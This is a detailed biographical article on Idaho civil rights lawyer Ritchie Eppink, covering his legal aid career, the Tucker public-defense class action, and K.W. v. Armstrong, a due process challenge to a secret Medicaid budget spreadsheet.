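# Richard (Ritchie) Eppink, Idaho civil rights lawyer and former legal director of the ACLU of Idaho

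## Legal education and legal-aid work in Idaho

Richard Alan Eppink, who goes by Ritchie, is a civil rights lawyer in Boise, Idaho. Eppink worked for the state's main legal aid organisation, then spent nine years choosing and managing cases as legal director of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Idaho, and later co-founded a nonprofit law firm, Wrest Collective. Outside Idaho, Eppink is known mostly for one lawsuit, *K.W. v. Armstrong*, about a spreadsheet formula that cut what Medicaid, the public health programme for people with low incomes, would spend on adults with developmental disabilities. A federal court found the system unconstitutional, and the White House cited the litigation in its 2022 *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*. In May 2023 a United States Senate committee invited Eppink to testify. In *AI in Government*, Eppink (2023) argued that if a basic Excel file can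 raise this many constitutional problems, more complex systems need safeguards even more.

### Law school and a Fulbright on explaining the law

The ACLU of Idaho's *Richard Alan Eppink*, an old staff page, lists Eppink as a graduate of the University of Virginia and the University of Idaho, but gives no degree, subject or year for Virginia. Eppink presumably earned a bachelor's degree there, since American law schools normally require one, but that is a guess.

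Eppink graduated from the University of Idaho College of Law in 2006, in a class of 89, and received the Award of Legal Achievement, which goes to the graduate with the highest cumulative grade point average. The June 2006 issue of the college's newsletter, *First Monday*, also lists Eppink as vice-president of the Student Bar Association. Eppink was also the national liaison between the American Bar Association's law student division and its committee on public education, which deals with teaching non-lawyers about law.

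Eppink was also managing editor of the *Idaho Law Review*'s symposium edition that year and chose its theme, "community justice". The University of Idaho (2006) listed the planned topics as community supervision in place of confinement, community-oriented policing, Navajo peacemaking and specialised drug courts. All of these move some part of criminal justice out of ordinary courtrooms and prisons and closer to the people it affects. The university said the symposium was the best attended the review had ever sponsored.

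Eppink's Fulbright Fellowship, a grant from the United States government's international exchange programme, extended the same interest to the civil side of the law through the study of public legal education. In Canada, a long-established network of government-funded agencies teaches residents about the law and their rights and duties under it. This work does not include training lawyers or advising people on their own cases. The University of Idaho (2006) announced in April that Eppink would take the Idaho bar exam in August and then go to Edmonton to work at the University of Alberta under Lois Gander, the director of its Legal Studies Program. It called Gander Canada's leading scholar of the field. Eppink also planned to build elements of the Canadian model into a civic engagement project in the United States, according to the May issue of the College of Law's *First Monday* (2006).

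It is unclear what became of that second half. Neither the ACLU's later biographies nor the Senate testimony mentions a finished study or an American programme modelled on Canadian ones. In the testimony's only sentence on the fellowship, Eppink describes it as a study of strategies for community education about legal rights and responsibilities.

Eppink continued to write about law. In 2018, the Idaho State Bar's *The Advocate* published an article by Eppink, then president of the Idaho Legal History Society, on the General Allotment Act of 1887. Congress used the act to break up tribal reservations into private plots, with 160 acres for the head of a household and less for everyone else, and to open the remaining land to white settlers. Eppink describes how Idaho's tribes fought back without weapons. A group of Nez Perce activists used the allotment process itself to settle old boundary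 disputes, demand treaty money the government had never paid and get rid of a corrupt agent. On Coeur d'Alene land, someone pulled up the surveyors' stakes during the night. When federal agents banned the Sun Dance at Fort Hall, the Shoshone-Bannock held it anyway, and 1,500 people came.

Eppink acknowledges that the tribes still lost a great deal (Coeur d'Alene holdings fell from 345,000 acres to 58,000). The article is a short history that draws on other people's books and makes no legal argument, though one aside would fit in a legal brief. When the Coeur d'Alene complained, an allotting agent replied that he was only doing a job and following the law, which Eppink calls "the refrain of so many bureaucrats through history".

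### "Justice Architect"

After the fellowship, Eppink went to work for Idaho Legal Aid Services. The ACLU's biographies and the testimony don't include his starting date, but it falls between the Canadian research, which could not have begun before autumn 2006, and May 2012, when he moved to the ACLU of Idaho.

Legal aid is free legal help in civil matters for people who cannot afford a lawyer, such as a woman seeking a protection order against a violent husband. Idaho Legal Aid Services, founded in 1967, does most of this work in the state and calls itself Idaho's largest nonprofit law firm. Its *About Us* page, from some years after Eppink left, lists seven regional offices and two satellites, three telephone advice lines, a unit for Idaho's reservations and another for migrant farmworkers. The Grassroots Justice Network's *Idaho Legal Aid Services* gives the income limit as 200% of the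 poverty line. Some of the organisation's work resembles what Eppink had gone to Canada to study. For example, a federal technology grant in 2002 paid for a public website with court forms and community legal education materials.

The organisation does this work to provide equal access to justice, according to its mission statement. Lawyers use "access to justice" to mean a person's practical ability to learn what the law provides, bring a problem before a court or an agency, and get a decision on the merits. It is a goal that people mostly cannot sue to enforce. The Supreme Court held in *Gideon v. Wainwright* (1963) that a state must supply a lawyer to a felony defendant too poor to hire one, but there is no general right to a lawyer in civil cases, so someone losing their house to a bank has to rely on whatever help they can find.

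NewsBF's *Civil justice lacking for Idahoans* (2013) reported on a University of Idaho study, released the year after Eppink left legal aid, which concluded that tens of thousands of Idahoans with low to moderate incomes were not getting their legal needs met. Public legal education addresses the part of that gap that comes from not knowing the law, but it does much less for someone who understands a foreclosure notice and has no lawyer to respond to it.

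Eppink's title at Idaho Legal Aid was "Justice Architect", which neither the ACLU nor Eppink's testimony explains. The fullest description of the job is in a hiring announcement from Eppink's next employer, the ACLU of Idaho, titled *Richard Eppink and Leo Morales join Idaho ACLU affiliate*. It says that in that job Eppink defended homeowners against what it called "the deceptive practices of big banks" when foreclosures were surging, and also represented victims of domestic or sexual violence. The announcement also lists other clients from Eppink's practice: entire residential communities facing the loss of their land, organisations seeking more open government, and adults with developmental disabilities across the state.

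An employer has reason to be generous when introducing a new hire, and the announcement includes no cases or results. It also does not link that second group of clients specifically to the legal aid job. Eppink testified that *K.W.* started at Idaho Legal Aid, which establishes the link for the adults with developmental disabilities, but there is no further evidence for the residential communities.

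Most of these clients had disputes with a private party, such as a bank or an abuser. The clients with disabilities had disputes with the state, which brings in procedural due process, the constitutional rule that government may not take a person's liberty or property without fair notice and a fair chance to contest the decision. If a state wants to cut the money that pays for a disabled man's care at home, it has to give him the reason and a real opportunity to show that the cut is a mistake. The rule governs how the state decides and doesn't guarantee him the money, so a client can have a good due process claim before anyone knows what the right amount would have been.

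A right like that is little help to someone who never reaches a lawyer. Eppink told the senators it was "a lucky coincidence" that the *K.W.* clients had made contact when a busy legal aid lawyer had time for them.

### What a federally funded lawyer could file

Much of the money for American legal aid comes through the Legal Services Corporation, a nonprofit that Congress created to distribute it, and comes with conditions. The condition that matters most for Eppink's later work concerns class actions, in which a few named people sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. For example, three tenants might sue a landlord for charging all four hundred tenants an unlawful fee, and a win would cover all four hundred.

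Lawyers at a programme that takes the corporation's money may not bring a class action. The rule in force while Eppink was at Idaho Legal Aid, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Class Actions* (2007), reads: "Recipients are prohibited from initiating or participating in any class action." The ban comes from restrictions that Congress attached to the corporation's funding in 1996 and has kept since. It applies to the whole organisation, so a recipient cannot use private donations to pay for a class action. A programme may, however, transfer its non-federal money to a separate entity that handles the restricted work, according to *1996*, a history of the restrictions.

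The Code of Federal Regulations' *Class Actions* defines a class action as a lawsuit that someone files as one, or that a court declares to be one, under Rule 23 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure or a state's equivalent. It defines "participating" as any involvement at any stage, before or after the court grants relief, including serving as co-counsel or filing a friend-of-the-court brief. The ban therefore prevents a legal aid lawyer from drafting the complaint and handing it to a private firm while staying on to help. It also applies partway through an ordinary lawsuit if a court declares the case a class action.

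But the test is procedural and depends on Rule 23, not on the number of plaintiffs or the ambition of the claim. A lawyer at Idaho Legal Aid could sue a state agency for one client and argue that the agency's whole method was unconstitutional, or file one complaint for several clients, each a named plaintiff with their own claim. *K.W.* began as a joint suit by thirteen people and only later became a class action. *What Can and Cannot Be Done*, an August 2012 guide to the restrictions, notes that programmes could also represent an individual who wanted to benefit from class relief a court had already ordered, or who wanted to leave the class.

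The practical difference is who gets the remedy. An agency that loses to thirteen plaintiffs has to fix only those thirteen cases. The agency or a later judge may choose to treat everyone else the same way, but the other people affected have no court order of their own. Legal aid lawyers could not go out and recruit them either. The Legal Services Corporation's *About Statutory Restrictions on LSC-Funded Organizations* lists soliciting clients in person among the barred activities, along with representing prisoners and most people who are not US citizens. Programmes also could not collect attorneys' fees from opponents they had beaten, which made them cheaper to fight than a private firm. Congress lifted that fee restriction in its spending act for fiscal year 2010.

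Conservatives who support the restrictions argue that they keep publicly funded lawyers working for individual clients instead of political causes. The concern is real, because lawyers in a class action can end up steering a case for thousands of people they have never met, paid for in part by taxpayers who dislike the cause. But under the restrictions, an unlawful rule that applies to everyone gets corrected one client at a time, which is a slow and expensive way to protect even individuals. The courts have left the choice to Congress. The ABA Journal's *9th Circuit Upholds Ban on Class Actions by Legal Aid Lawyers* reported that the federal appeals court whose territory includes Idaho ruled 2-1 that the restrictions are constitutional and do not discriminate against any viewpoint.

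Legal aid lawyers in Idaho could take large cases even under the federal restrictions. Howard Belodoff spent 45 years at Idaho Legal Aid and won thirteen appeals in that same court, according to the Legal Services Corporation's *Howard Belodoff*. One of his cases was *Martin v. Boise*, a challenge to the city's ordinance against camping in public. After about a decade, it ended in a settlement under which Boise may not punish people for being homeless when no shelter is available.

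In May 2012 Eppink left for the ACLU of Idaho, which is not bound by those limits. It is the state affiliate of the American Civil Liberties Union, a nonprofit that litigates and campaigns for civil liberties, and it takes no Legal Services Corporation money. It had recently won a lawsuit over a privately run prison, for example, while federally funded programmes have to turn away prisoners. No source supports the idea that the class action ban prompted his move. In the hiring announcement Eppink spoke of standing up for liberty and the constitution in Idaho, and the Senate testimony lists the two jobs in sequence without comment on the change.

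## Constitutional litigation as legal director of the ACLU of Idaho

Eppink counts nine years as legal director from May 2012, which puts the end of the job in about spring 2021. That timing fits the ACLU of Idaho's advertisement for a successor, *Legal Director*, which gives 22 February 2021 as the date it would begin reviewing applications. The affiliate's *Paul Carlos Southwick* lists Southwick as the current legal director, though an old staff page still gives Eppink that title.

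The 2021 advertisement describes the legal director's job as Eppink left it. The director would choose the affiliate's cases, interview clients, take depositions, try cases in state and federal court, handle appeals and negotiate settlements. The director would also recruit volunteer lawyers, supervise the legal staff, arrange research on bills for colleagues, speak to the press and meet donors. The expected salary was between $60,000 and $80,000, and the affiliate had eight full-time and two part-time employees. It may have wanted a narrower role in 2012, when it had about 1,500 members.

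An office of that size has to turn most problems away. The ACLU of Idaho's *In the Courts* asks residents to report civil liberties violations so that the legal department can identify the major threats, and it calls volunteer lawyers' work crucial. At legal aid, a client's need can be reason enough to take a case, but a legal director also has to consider whether many others have the same complaint and whether a judge could fix the common cause.

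In *Hot Under Our Collars*, a column for the affiliate's newsletter, Eppink (2012) cheerfully described the legal department's first months under new leadership. He invited supporters to visit and browse papers that a "furtive state government" had tried to withhold as trade secrets or under executive privilege, until courts forced their release. Visitors could also see the 43-star flag that had flown for seven months over Occupy Boise, a protest camp beside the statehouse, and now hung in his office.

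On 7 May 2015 the *Idaho Statesman* published Eppink's opinion piece "We Must Always Be Impatient for Justice", which the ACLU of Idaho reposted. Six weeks later the ACLU filed *Tucker v. State of Idaho*, a class action over the lawyers Idaho provides to poor criminal defendants. The case went on for more than eleven years.

### The claim in *Tucker*

Idaho had delegated its duty under *Gideon* to its 44 counties, which paid for defence lawyers out of local property taxes. The natural result was 44 different systems of varying quality, according to the Idaho Fourth Judicial District Court's *Amended Memorandum Decision and Order*. In a 2010 report requested by the state, the National Legal Aid and Defender Association found unconstitutional systems in all seven counties it reviewed, according to the ACLU of Idaho's *Public Defense Reform*.

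The legislature responded in 2014 by creating a Public Defense Commission and banning new fixed-fee contracts, under which a county pays a lawyer a set sum for its cases. The commission was required to write rules on training and caseload reporting, recommend legislation and meet every quarter. The plaintiffs alleged that by June 2015 it had written none of those rules.

Three of the four named plaintiffs, Tracy Tucker, Jason Sharp and Jeremy Payne, had no lawyer at their first hearings, where a judge set bail they could not afford. Tucker spent three months in jail, Sharp two weeks and Payne five months. Payne estimated having had 30 to 45 minutes in total with a lawyer since the case began. The fourth plaintiff, Naomi Morley, had a lawyer who appeared by video, but the two had no chance to speak during the hearing. The state scrapped the vehicle at the centre of Morley's case before the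 defence could examine it.

A defendant with a bad lawyer usually complains afterwards, under *Strickland v. Washington* (1984). The defendant must show that the lawyer's work was deficient and that this prejudiced the outcome. A court that agrees can throw out the conviction, but if the lawyer failed because of having too many clients to represent properly, the ruling doesn't help the other clients.

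The *Tucker* plaintiffs asked a court to declare Idaho's whole public defense system unconstitutional and order the state to propose a new one, with workload limits and training standards, which the court would approve and then monitor. They sought nothing in their own criminal cases. The ACLU of Idaho's older case page, *Tucker v. State of Idaho*, lists Eppink first among five attorneys. The national ACLU and Hogan Lovells, a global law firm working without a fee, joined the affiliate. Attorneys on the suit said it was the first of its kind against an entire state, according to KIVI's *Judge dismisses ACLU public defense lawsuit*.

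### Who has to fix it

The state first argued that the plaintiffs had sued the wrong people, since the counties ran public defence. In January 2016 Judge Samuel Hoagland dismissed the case on grounds of standing (whether these plaintiffs could bring the claim), ripeness (whether it was too early) and the separation of powers. In his view, the plaintiffs wanted him to "intervene and supersede in every single case".

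The plaintiffs appealed, and the U.S. Department of Justice filed a brief supporting them, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Tucker v. State of Idaho*. In April 2017 the Idaho Supreme Court revived most of the suit. The opinion lists Eppink as counsel for the plaintiffs, though his colleague Jason Williamson argued the appeal.

In *Tucker v. State of Idaho*, Chief Justice Burdick (2017) first addressed sovereign immunity, the rule that nobody can sue a government without its consent. The court had never decided whether the rule protects Idaho from claims under the state constitution. It held that the rule does not apply when someone alleges a constitutional violation, because people would otherwise have no way to enforce their rights against the state. The holding helps anyone who sues Idaho under its constitution.

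On injury, the trial judge had examined each plaintiff's criminal case, as *Strickland* requires, but Burdick held that this was the wrong test for a claim about a system. The plaintiffs only had to allege that defendants were going without counsel at critical stages of a prosecution. An actual denial of counsel means that no lawyer is there, as at the three bail hearings. A constructive denial means that there is a lawyer, but the circumstances are so bad that even a fully competent one would be very unlikely to help. Morley's and Payne's complaints about overloaded lawyers were claims of constructive denial.

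The court then considered who had caused the injury and who could remedy it. A state may delegate the work of public defence, but it remains ultimately responsible. Because the plaintiffs described failures across Idaho that no county could repair, "the State must implement the remedy". The commission stayed in the case because its rules would bind the counties. The governor did not stay in the case because a general duty to see that the laws are carried out was too weakly linked to what happened in county courtrooms.

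The ACLU of Idaho has quoted the line about the remedy ever since. It ended the argument that 44 county governments were the proper defendants. But the court was deciding only whether the case could go ahead, and nobody had yet proved that there was anything to remedy.

### Thirty thousand feet and three feet

In January 2018 Hoagland certified the class. It covered everyone in Idaho who faced, or would later face, a charge that could lead to confinement and who could not pay the full cost of a defence. Including future defendants mattered because most criminal cases end long before a civil suit of this size does. The state objected that people's experiences with public defenders differed too much for a single lawsuit. Hoagland answered that their cases raised the same main questions, such as whether the state had failed to fund and supervise the system. Federal funding rules had kept Eppink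 from bringing class actions like this one at legal aid.

The Idaho Association of Counties' *Tucker v. Idaho*, a set of slides by the state's lawyers, counts 218,571 documents and 49 depositions in the case between 2017 and 2019, including 17 depositions of public defenders. Both sides then asked for judgment without a trial, and Hoagland refused both in March 2019. There was no settled rule on what the plaintiffs had to prove, so he recommended that the Supreme Court set one before the case continued. The Idaho Supreme Court's *Tucker v. State* (2020), a notice of the argument, describes the standard of proof as the "singular issue" on appeal.

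The plaintiffs wanted to prove their case with statistics and national caseload standards, while the state wanted the judge to look closely at what had happened to individual defendants. In 2021 the court held that a judge needs both perspectives, which it called the views from 30,000 feet and from three feet. To win, the plaintiffs would have to show that the system more likely than not had "widespread, persistent structural deficiencies" that would probably lead to actual or constructive denials of counsel.

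The plaintiffs could use their statistics but could not rely on them alone, and they had to prove future harm. The last requirement turned out to hurt their case most, because if the state replaced the system before trial, several years of evidence about the old one would be much less useful for showing what would happen next.

The case went back to Hoagland in April 2021, at about the time Eppink's tenure ended. He later set a trial for October 2023.

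### Reform, and a case without a trial

The trial never took place. In 2022 the legislature moved the cost of public defence from the counties to the state, and in 2023 it passed the State Public Defender Act, which created a state agency to provide that defence. East Idaho News' *Idaho Supreme Court weighs arguments in state public defense system case* credits the lawsuit with prompting the changes. The state's lawyers said Idaho was already working on the problem before the suit, and the 2010 study supports them. But the first state money for trial-level defence, $5 million, came in March 2016, nine months after the ACLU sued, and full state funding came a year after the 2021 ruling. The lawsuit probably deserves a good part of the credit, though the dates alone can't prove it.

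In February 2024 Hoagland dismissed the case again, this time for "prudential mootness". That doctrine allows a judge to decline to act in a live dispute if events have made a court order unnecessary or even harmful. He thought the new act made future harm unlikely and that any plan of his own would closely resemble it. The NACDL's *Tucker v. Idaho*, a brief that two associations of criminal defence lawyers filed for the plaintiffs, quotes him calling the reforms a "sincere and genuine promise".

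The judge had "serious concerns" about the existing service and wrote that time would tell whether the promises were empty, according to the ACLU of Idaho. His order also permanently barred the state from returning to the county system, as Brown (2024) reported. The plaintiffs therefore won a ban on the arrangement they had sued over, but the judge did not find it unconstitutional or order supervision of its replacement. They appealed for the third time.

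The state took over public defense on 1 October 2024, and the plaintiffs returned to court with an emergency motion on 23 December. Boise State Public Radio's *The ACLU files motion over Idaho's public defense system* names Eppink, who had left the legal director's job more than three years earlier, as one of the lead attorneys. The ACLU of Idaho's current case page, *Tucker v. State of Idaho*, also lists Eppink's later firm, Wrest Collective.

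The motion argued that the takeover had made things worse. Brown reported that, according to the motion, nearly a quarter of the lawyers in Ada County's public defender office had resigned since mid-August, some over pay cuts under the new system. Kootenai County had 11 public defenders and needed 26. On one day there, 17 people appeared at misdemeanour arraignments without a lawyer. One judge dismissed the charges against a defendant, citing the new office's "ineptitude" in finding counsel.

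The plaintiffs asked the justices to order the release of anyone in custody who had gone at least seven days without contact with their assigned lawyer. They also asked for an outside monitor and regular public reports. Sworn statements from attorneys supported the plaintiffs' allegations, but the motion faced a procedural obstacle. Appeal courts normally work from the evidence that the trial judge had, and the state asked the justices to decide whether they would consider anything new. The justices denied the motion in February 2025.

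### The state's answer

Labrador, Hurst and colleagues (2024) argued for dismissal in *Respondents' Brief*, a month before the emergency motion. They wrote that the state had abolished the county system the plaintiffs complained about, and that the plaintiffs had not challenged the act that created its replacement, which was less than two months old. They argued that a trial of about 40 days on evidence from the old system would waste public money, and that a court-ordered plan would at best duplicate what the legislature had already done. They also denied that the plaintiffs had ever proved their claims about the old system and called their statistics misleading.

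Much of this is persuasive. The complaint had asked for a plan for a statewide system of public defence, and the ACLU of Idaho's case page called on the state to "establish and fund" one. Idaho did both. When the justices heard the appeal in August 2025, Joe Cavanaugh of Hogan Lovells told them that the plaintiffs had never asked for a particular model, only for a system that met constitutional requirements. That is fair, but it understates the state's concession.

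The same case page had also included a call for uniform standards on workloads, performance and training. The state's answer to that call is weaker. A state agency can overload its lawyers just as a county can, and according to the emergency motion, the act does not require professional standards, oversight procedures or reporting systems.

At the argument, the state's lawyer, Joe Aldridge, said that the new system had addressed the issues in the lawsuit. He also said that it was too soon to know whether the system had widespread structural defects, and that finding out would take "probably a few years". These positions are hard to reconcile, and the second is more honest. It may also have been all the state needed, since Hoagland had dismissed the case based on a promise rather than results.

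East Idaho News reported that several justices doubted whether they could use the December evidence to judge the system as it stood in August. Justice Gregory Moeller said circumstances had changed so much that "you would almost be forced to start over". The public defender's office had 21 openings for lawyers that day, though some were new positions in four offices that the legislature had just added.

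The plaintiffs had support beyond the usual civil liberties groups and defence lawyers. Two former state attorneys general argued for reversal in the *Brief of Former Idaho Attorneys General Wayne Kidwell and W. Anthony Park*, though their old office was defending the case. In March 2026, while the justices were still deciding, Idaho made what the ACLU of Idaho called major cuts to the state public defender's budget, despite warnings from the office's chief.

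In late October 2026, a split Idaho Supreme Court upheld the dismissal (Dawson, 2026, *Idaho Supreme Court upholds dismissal of long running public defense lawsuit*). According to the ACLU of Idaho, the vote was three to two, and the majority declined to rule on whether the state's public defence system is constitutional. The case never reached the trial that Eppink and the other lawyers had spent years preparing for. Anyone who brings the claim again will probably have to base it on what has happened in Idaho's courtrooms since October 2024.

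## How a Medicaid budget formula became a due process case

Eppink joined the ACLU of Idaho in May 2012 and brought with him *K.W. v. Armstrong*, a lawsuit filed four months earlier. Unlike *Tucker*, it led to a ruling that a statewide system was unconstitutional. More than nine years later, the state still had not replaced the system.

The system serves adults with developmental disabilities who qualify for a place in an institution but choose to live at home or in their community. Medicaid pays for help there instead, which can cost the government less. Each year the Idaho Department of Health and Welfare sets a budget for each person, the presumptive maximum that Medicaid will pay providers for that person's disability services over the next twelve months.

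In 2011, clients began receiving notices of much lower budgets in the mail. *Amended Consolidated Class Action Complaint* (Eppink, Piotrowski and Durand, 2014) gives the figures for each client. The budget for Matthew S., a 40-year-old man who had lived in the same kind of family placement since 1996, fell 35%, from $52,677.91 to $34,059.11. The state's assessor had noted that fewer services would mean less independence or lost skills. Another client, N.R., had her budget cut by 23%, although her assessor had recorded no change in her needs. None of the clients' notices gave a reason.

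Eppink, then at Idaho Legal Aid Services, wrote to the department to ask how it turned assessment results into budgets. Its lawyers replied that the method was a "trade secret". Eppink later called the letter naive, but the complaint cites a provision of the Medicaid Act that requires the state to keep its budget method "open to public inspection".

The suit began on 18 January 2012, according to the ACLU of Idaho's *K.W. v. Armstrong*. Eppink counts thirteen original plaintiffs, which matches the list of parties in Smith and Clifton's *K.W. ex rel. D.W. v. Armstrong* (2015). That list also includes three people from a similar suit that the court merged with this one, so later documents refer to sixteen plaintiffs.

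K.W., the lead plaintiff, had severe epilepsy and needed care around the clock. He won an appeal one year, when a hearing officer restored his budget to $102,380 because the alternative was an institution that would cost the state more. The next year, the formula set it at $72,149.30. Courthouse News Service's *What's the Big Secret?* quotes the plaintiffs' description of the method as "a hat from which IDHW [the department] magically pulls dollar figures".

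Sixteen days after the filing, Eppink argued for and won an emergency order. In the *Temporary Restraining Order* (2012), Judge B. Lynn Winmill of the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho ordered the department to restore the plaintiffs' services to their level before July 2011. The two sides then agreed on the terms of a preliminary injunction that required the department to release the documents behind the budgets. The trade secret was a set of formulas that computed each person's budget in hidden cells of what Eppink described as a fairly basic Microsoft Excel spreadsheet.

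### From two questionnaires to a dollar figure

The U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016) explains how the spreadsheet worked. An assessor visited someone like Matthew and a guardian or relative, and completed two assessment instruments, which are questionnaires that the assessor scores. The results went into the formula that set the budget.

The department had written one of the instruments, the Inventory of Individual Needs, which had about six pages of boxes on matters such as mobility, medication, feeding and living situation. The other, the Scales of Independent Behavior–Revised (SIB-R), came from a commercial publisher. Its booklet of about 20 pages listed tasks such as copying a circle or asking for food to be passed, and the assessor rated how well the person did each one. A few points could change a budget by thousands of dollars,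 and the assessor added up the scores, copied them onto worksheets by hand and typed the results into the computer.

The spreadsheet started from a fixed sum, the "constant", and added or subtracted an amount for each answer. For one plaintiff, K.C., the constant was $24,476.75. The spreadsheet subtracted $3,190.68 for her age and added $8,881.87 for her living situation, giving a subtotal of $30,167.94 before it counted the remaining answers.

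The department had changed the constant, the variables and their weights in July 2011, according to Midpage, a legal research service. Courthouse News Service reported that the constant fell from $54,965 to $24,476. If both figures applied to Matthew, his answers had subtracted about $2,300 from the old constant and now added about $9,600 to the new one. That gain of nearly $12,000 offset only part of the roughly $30,500 drop in the constant, which left him with the $18,600 loss.

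The Senate testimony is the only account in Eppink's own words of how the department arrived at these amounts. An employee used statistical software to predict what people would spend, based on their assessments and past spending. Staff had brainstormed the questions in the inventory and never validated them. Officials acknowledged under oath that budgets had dropped after the department re-ran the model, but none could explain why some had dropped so far. Each witness named a colleague who might know, until the finger-pointing "had gone around in circles".

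### The due process argument

The early injunction protected only the people who had sued. The department stopped sending them the faulty notices but kept sending the notices to everyone else in the programme, as Eppink complained in an ACLU of Idaho statement. Eppink, no longer subject to legal aid's ban on class actions, asked the court to certify a class. Winmill certified a class of all 3,600 or so participants, as well as applicants, and extended the injunction to them. The extension restored more than $16 million in assistance, according to the ACLU of Idaho's *Injunction will restore over $16 million in assistance to adults*.

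Due process applied only if a Medicaid budget counted as property. The state appealed the wider injunction, and Eppink argued the case for the plaintiffs. In June 2015 the Ninth Circuit appeals court held that participants have "a property interest in their benefits" and that the 2011 notices were inadequate because they did not explain why budgets had gone down.

To decide how much protection a cut requires, a judge follows *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) and weighs what the person stands to lose, the risk of a mistake and how much extra safeguards would reduce it, and the burden those safeguards would place on the government. Nobody disputed that the plaintiffs had a lot to lose, and most of the argument was about the risk of mistakes.

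The U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho found many errors in the data behind the formula. The department had started with 3,512 records from 2009 and 2010. It threw out about 1,300 as plainly wrong, and another 643 had Medicaid numbers that matched nothing in its systems. One record gave a participant a budget of $24 million. The department eventually loaded 998 records into its statistical software, but the software could use only 733, and the department did not find out why at the time.

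Winmill put the loss at 66%, but 733 is 21% of 3,512, so the loss was 79%. He seems to have left out the 1,300 records that the department discarded first. Eppink's "more than two thirds" is correct with or without those records.

The department answered that 733 records were still a statistically significant sample. Its own research analyst, Derrick Snow, weakened that defence by finding that the records had not dropped out at random. A region around the city of Caldwell was substantially underrepresented, probably because its record-keeping had changed. Winmill also thought that so many known errors made undiscovered ones likely.

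The state's estimates of the formula's results also damaged its case. A programme manager said that about 15% of participants might need more than the formula gave them, and Snow put the figure at up to 10%. Those percentages amount to roughly 360 to 540 people. The department pointed out that the average participant used less than the authorised budget, but Winmill wrote that "averages do not negate specifics". The average is relevant to the programme's total spending, but it doesn't show that the budget is enough for someone whose needs are unusual.

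The department knew it should recalculate the formula every year but had not done so. It had never checked how many people received too little. The programme manager, Jean Christensen, testified that the department had always meant to test the tool but stopped on legal advice once the lawsuit began.

### Why human review did not save the system

A budget formula that doesn't work for everyone can be lawful if the people it doesn't work for have a good way to object. Idaho once had something close to that. Participants could ask a team of staff to reconsider their budgets, and 62% of the budgets reconsidered went up. Christie Mathwig was a client in rural Idaho who needed help day and night. Her 2010 budget rose from $53,119.69 to $105,500.

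The 62% figure shows that staff often disagreed with the formula when they looked at a disputed case. It is not an estimate of how often the formula was wrong overall, because people who thought their budgets were adequate had little reason to ask for reconsideration. The department abolished the reconsideration process in July 2011, the same month it changed the formula.

After that, an appeal started with an informal review by one of two programme managers. They could raise a budget only if the person's "health and safety" required it, but neither the legislature nor the department had defined that phrase. Christensen used her own judgement, and the people she turned down did not learn why.

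The next step was a hearing, but hearing officers could not change a budget. They could only uphold the department's decision or send it back. Eppink and colleagues cite one officer who ruled that the algorithm's result was the budget, provided the department had entered the correct information.

Participants also could not bring the SIB-R booklet to the hearing. They could look at particular questions and answers but not copy them, so a man whose assessor had overrated his ability to dress himself had no document to prove it. The publisher, Houghton Mifflin Harcourt, said that copying would cost it a lot of money and that people could prepare for the test if they knew the questions. Winmill took these concerns seriously but thought a protective order could address most of them, since a person appealing would usually need only the scoring pages and worksheets. He weighed the concerns against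 the risk that someone would lose care because of an error nobody could expose.

An appeal also took hours of gathering documents and witnesses, followed by a hearing that usually lasted two to four hours. Penny Klossner, a service coordinator, said most of her clients could not read the notice. In March 2015, 859 participants had neither a legal guardian nor a close relative living with them. When a lawyer asked Christensen how the department made sure such a person's appeal got filed if no coordinator would volunteer, she answered, "I'm not aware that we do anything."

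People were involved at every stage of the process, but someone with a wrong budget had little chance of proving the error to anyone who could correct it. On 28 March 2016 Winmill ruled that the tool's unreliability arbitrarily deprived participants of their property. He gave the department 90 days to file plans for improving and regularly testing the tool, defining "health and safety", making the relevant parts of the booklet available, and securing a competent helper for each participant before confirming a cut. He also rejected the department's third attempt at a notice, though he thought a small change would fix it.

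The ruling does not forbid states to set budgets by formula. "The Court is not requiring perfection here," Winmill wrote, and he left the two sides to fix the tool because their experts disagreed about how to do it. He also dismissed the plaintiffs' claim that the budget limits, on their face, discriminated against people with developmental disabilities. He refused to hold that every cut made for budgetary reasons would put someone at serious risk of being institutionalized, because the risk would depend on each person's circumstances.

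Winmill awarded the plaintiffs $400,234.26 in interim attorneys' fees and remarked that the department had fought them on every issue. Eppink said that three experts (a statistician, a specialist in allocating Medicaid money and one in developmental disability) cost over $40,000. The legal team spent more than 2,000 hours winning the ruling and reaching a settlement.

### The settlement and another secret manual

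The two sides settled in 2016, and Winmill approved the agreement in January 2017. The department promised a new budget tool, which it aimed to finish in about two years. Meanwhile it would keep using the old one with protections. The main protection, which the Idaho Department of Health and Welfare's *About the KW Lawsuit* calls the injunction budget, lets a person keep the highest budget they have had since 1 July 2011. Participants could also copy their SIB-R booklets and get a trained representative, paid for by Medicaid, to help with an appeal.

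The department chose the Supports Intensity Scale–Adult Version (SIS-A), from the American Association on Intellectual and Developmental Disabilities, as its new tool. For each of its 49 items, the assessor and the participant try to agree on the type, frequency and duration of support the participant needs, and score each of the three from 0 to 4. The department planned to use the results to place people in support levels, then price a typical package of services for each level and living arrangement.

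In late 2021 the class's lawyers asked for access to the manual that assessors follow. The publisher refused because it wanted only trained assessors to use the manual and was concerned about standardisation and its property rights. The department worried that the publisher would end the contract and leave Idaho without an assessment instrument. It also argued that participants didn't need the manual, since their budget notices would include every rating and the scoring key.

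In April 2023, before the court ruled, the publisher did what the state had feared and gave notice that it would not renew its contract with Idaho's assessment company. The publisher later offered to renegotiate, but only if participants never received the manual. Eppink pointed out that the publisher was selling the manual on its website for $130.

In August 2023 Magistrate Judge Candy Dale refused to let the department withhold the manual. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2023), only the manual lists what an assessor should consider before scoring an item such as interacting with community members. Without it, a participant could see a score of 2 but could not show that the assessor had reached it improperly. Dale called the assessment a "black box" for participants.

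Her order was narrower than the ACLU of Idaho suggested in its press release, *Federal Court Rules Against Idaho Medicaid Program* (2023), where it called the publisher's policy unconstitutional. She held that due process may require access to all or part of the manual once someone faces a budget cut, and she suggested that independent assessors with access to it might be enough instead. The ACLU also noted that 20 states and the District of Columbia used the same scale. A magistrate judge's order in Idaho does not bind them, though their lawyers can cite it. The department asked the court to reconsider, but the court let the decision stand in March 2024.

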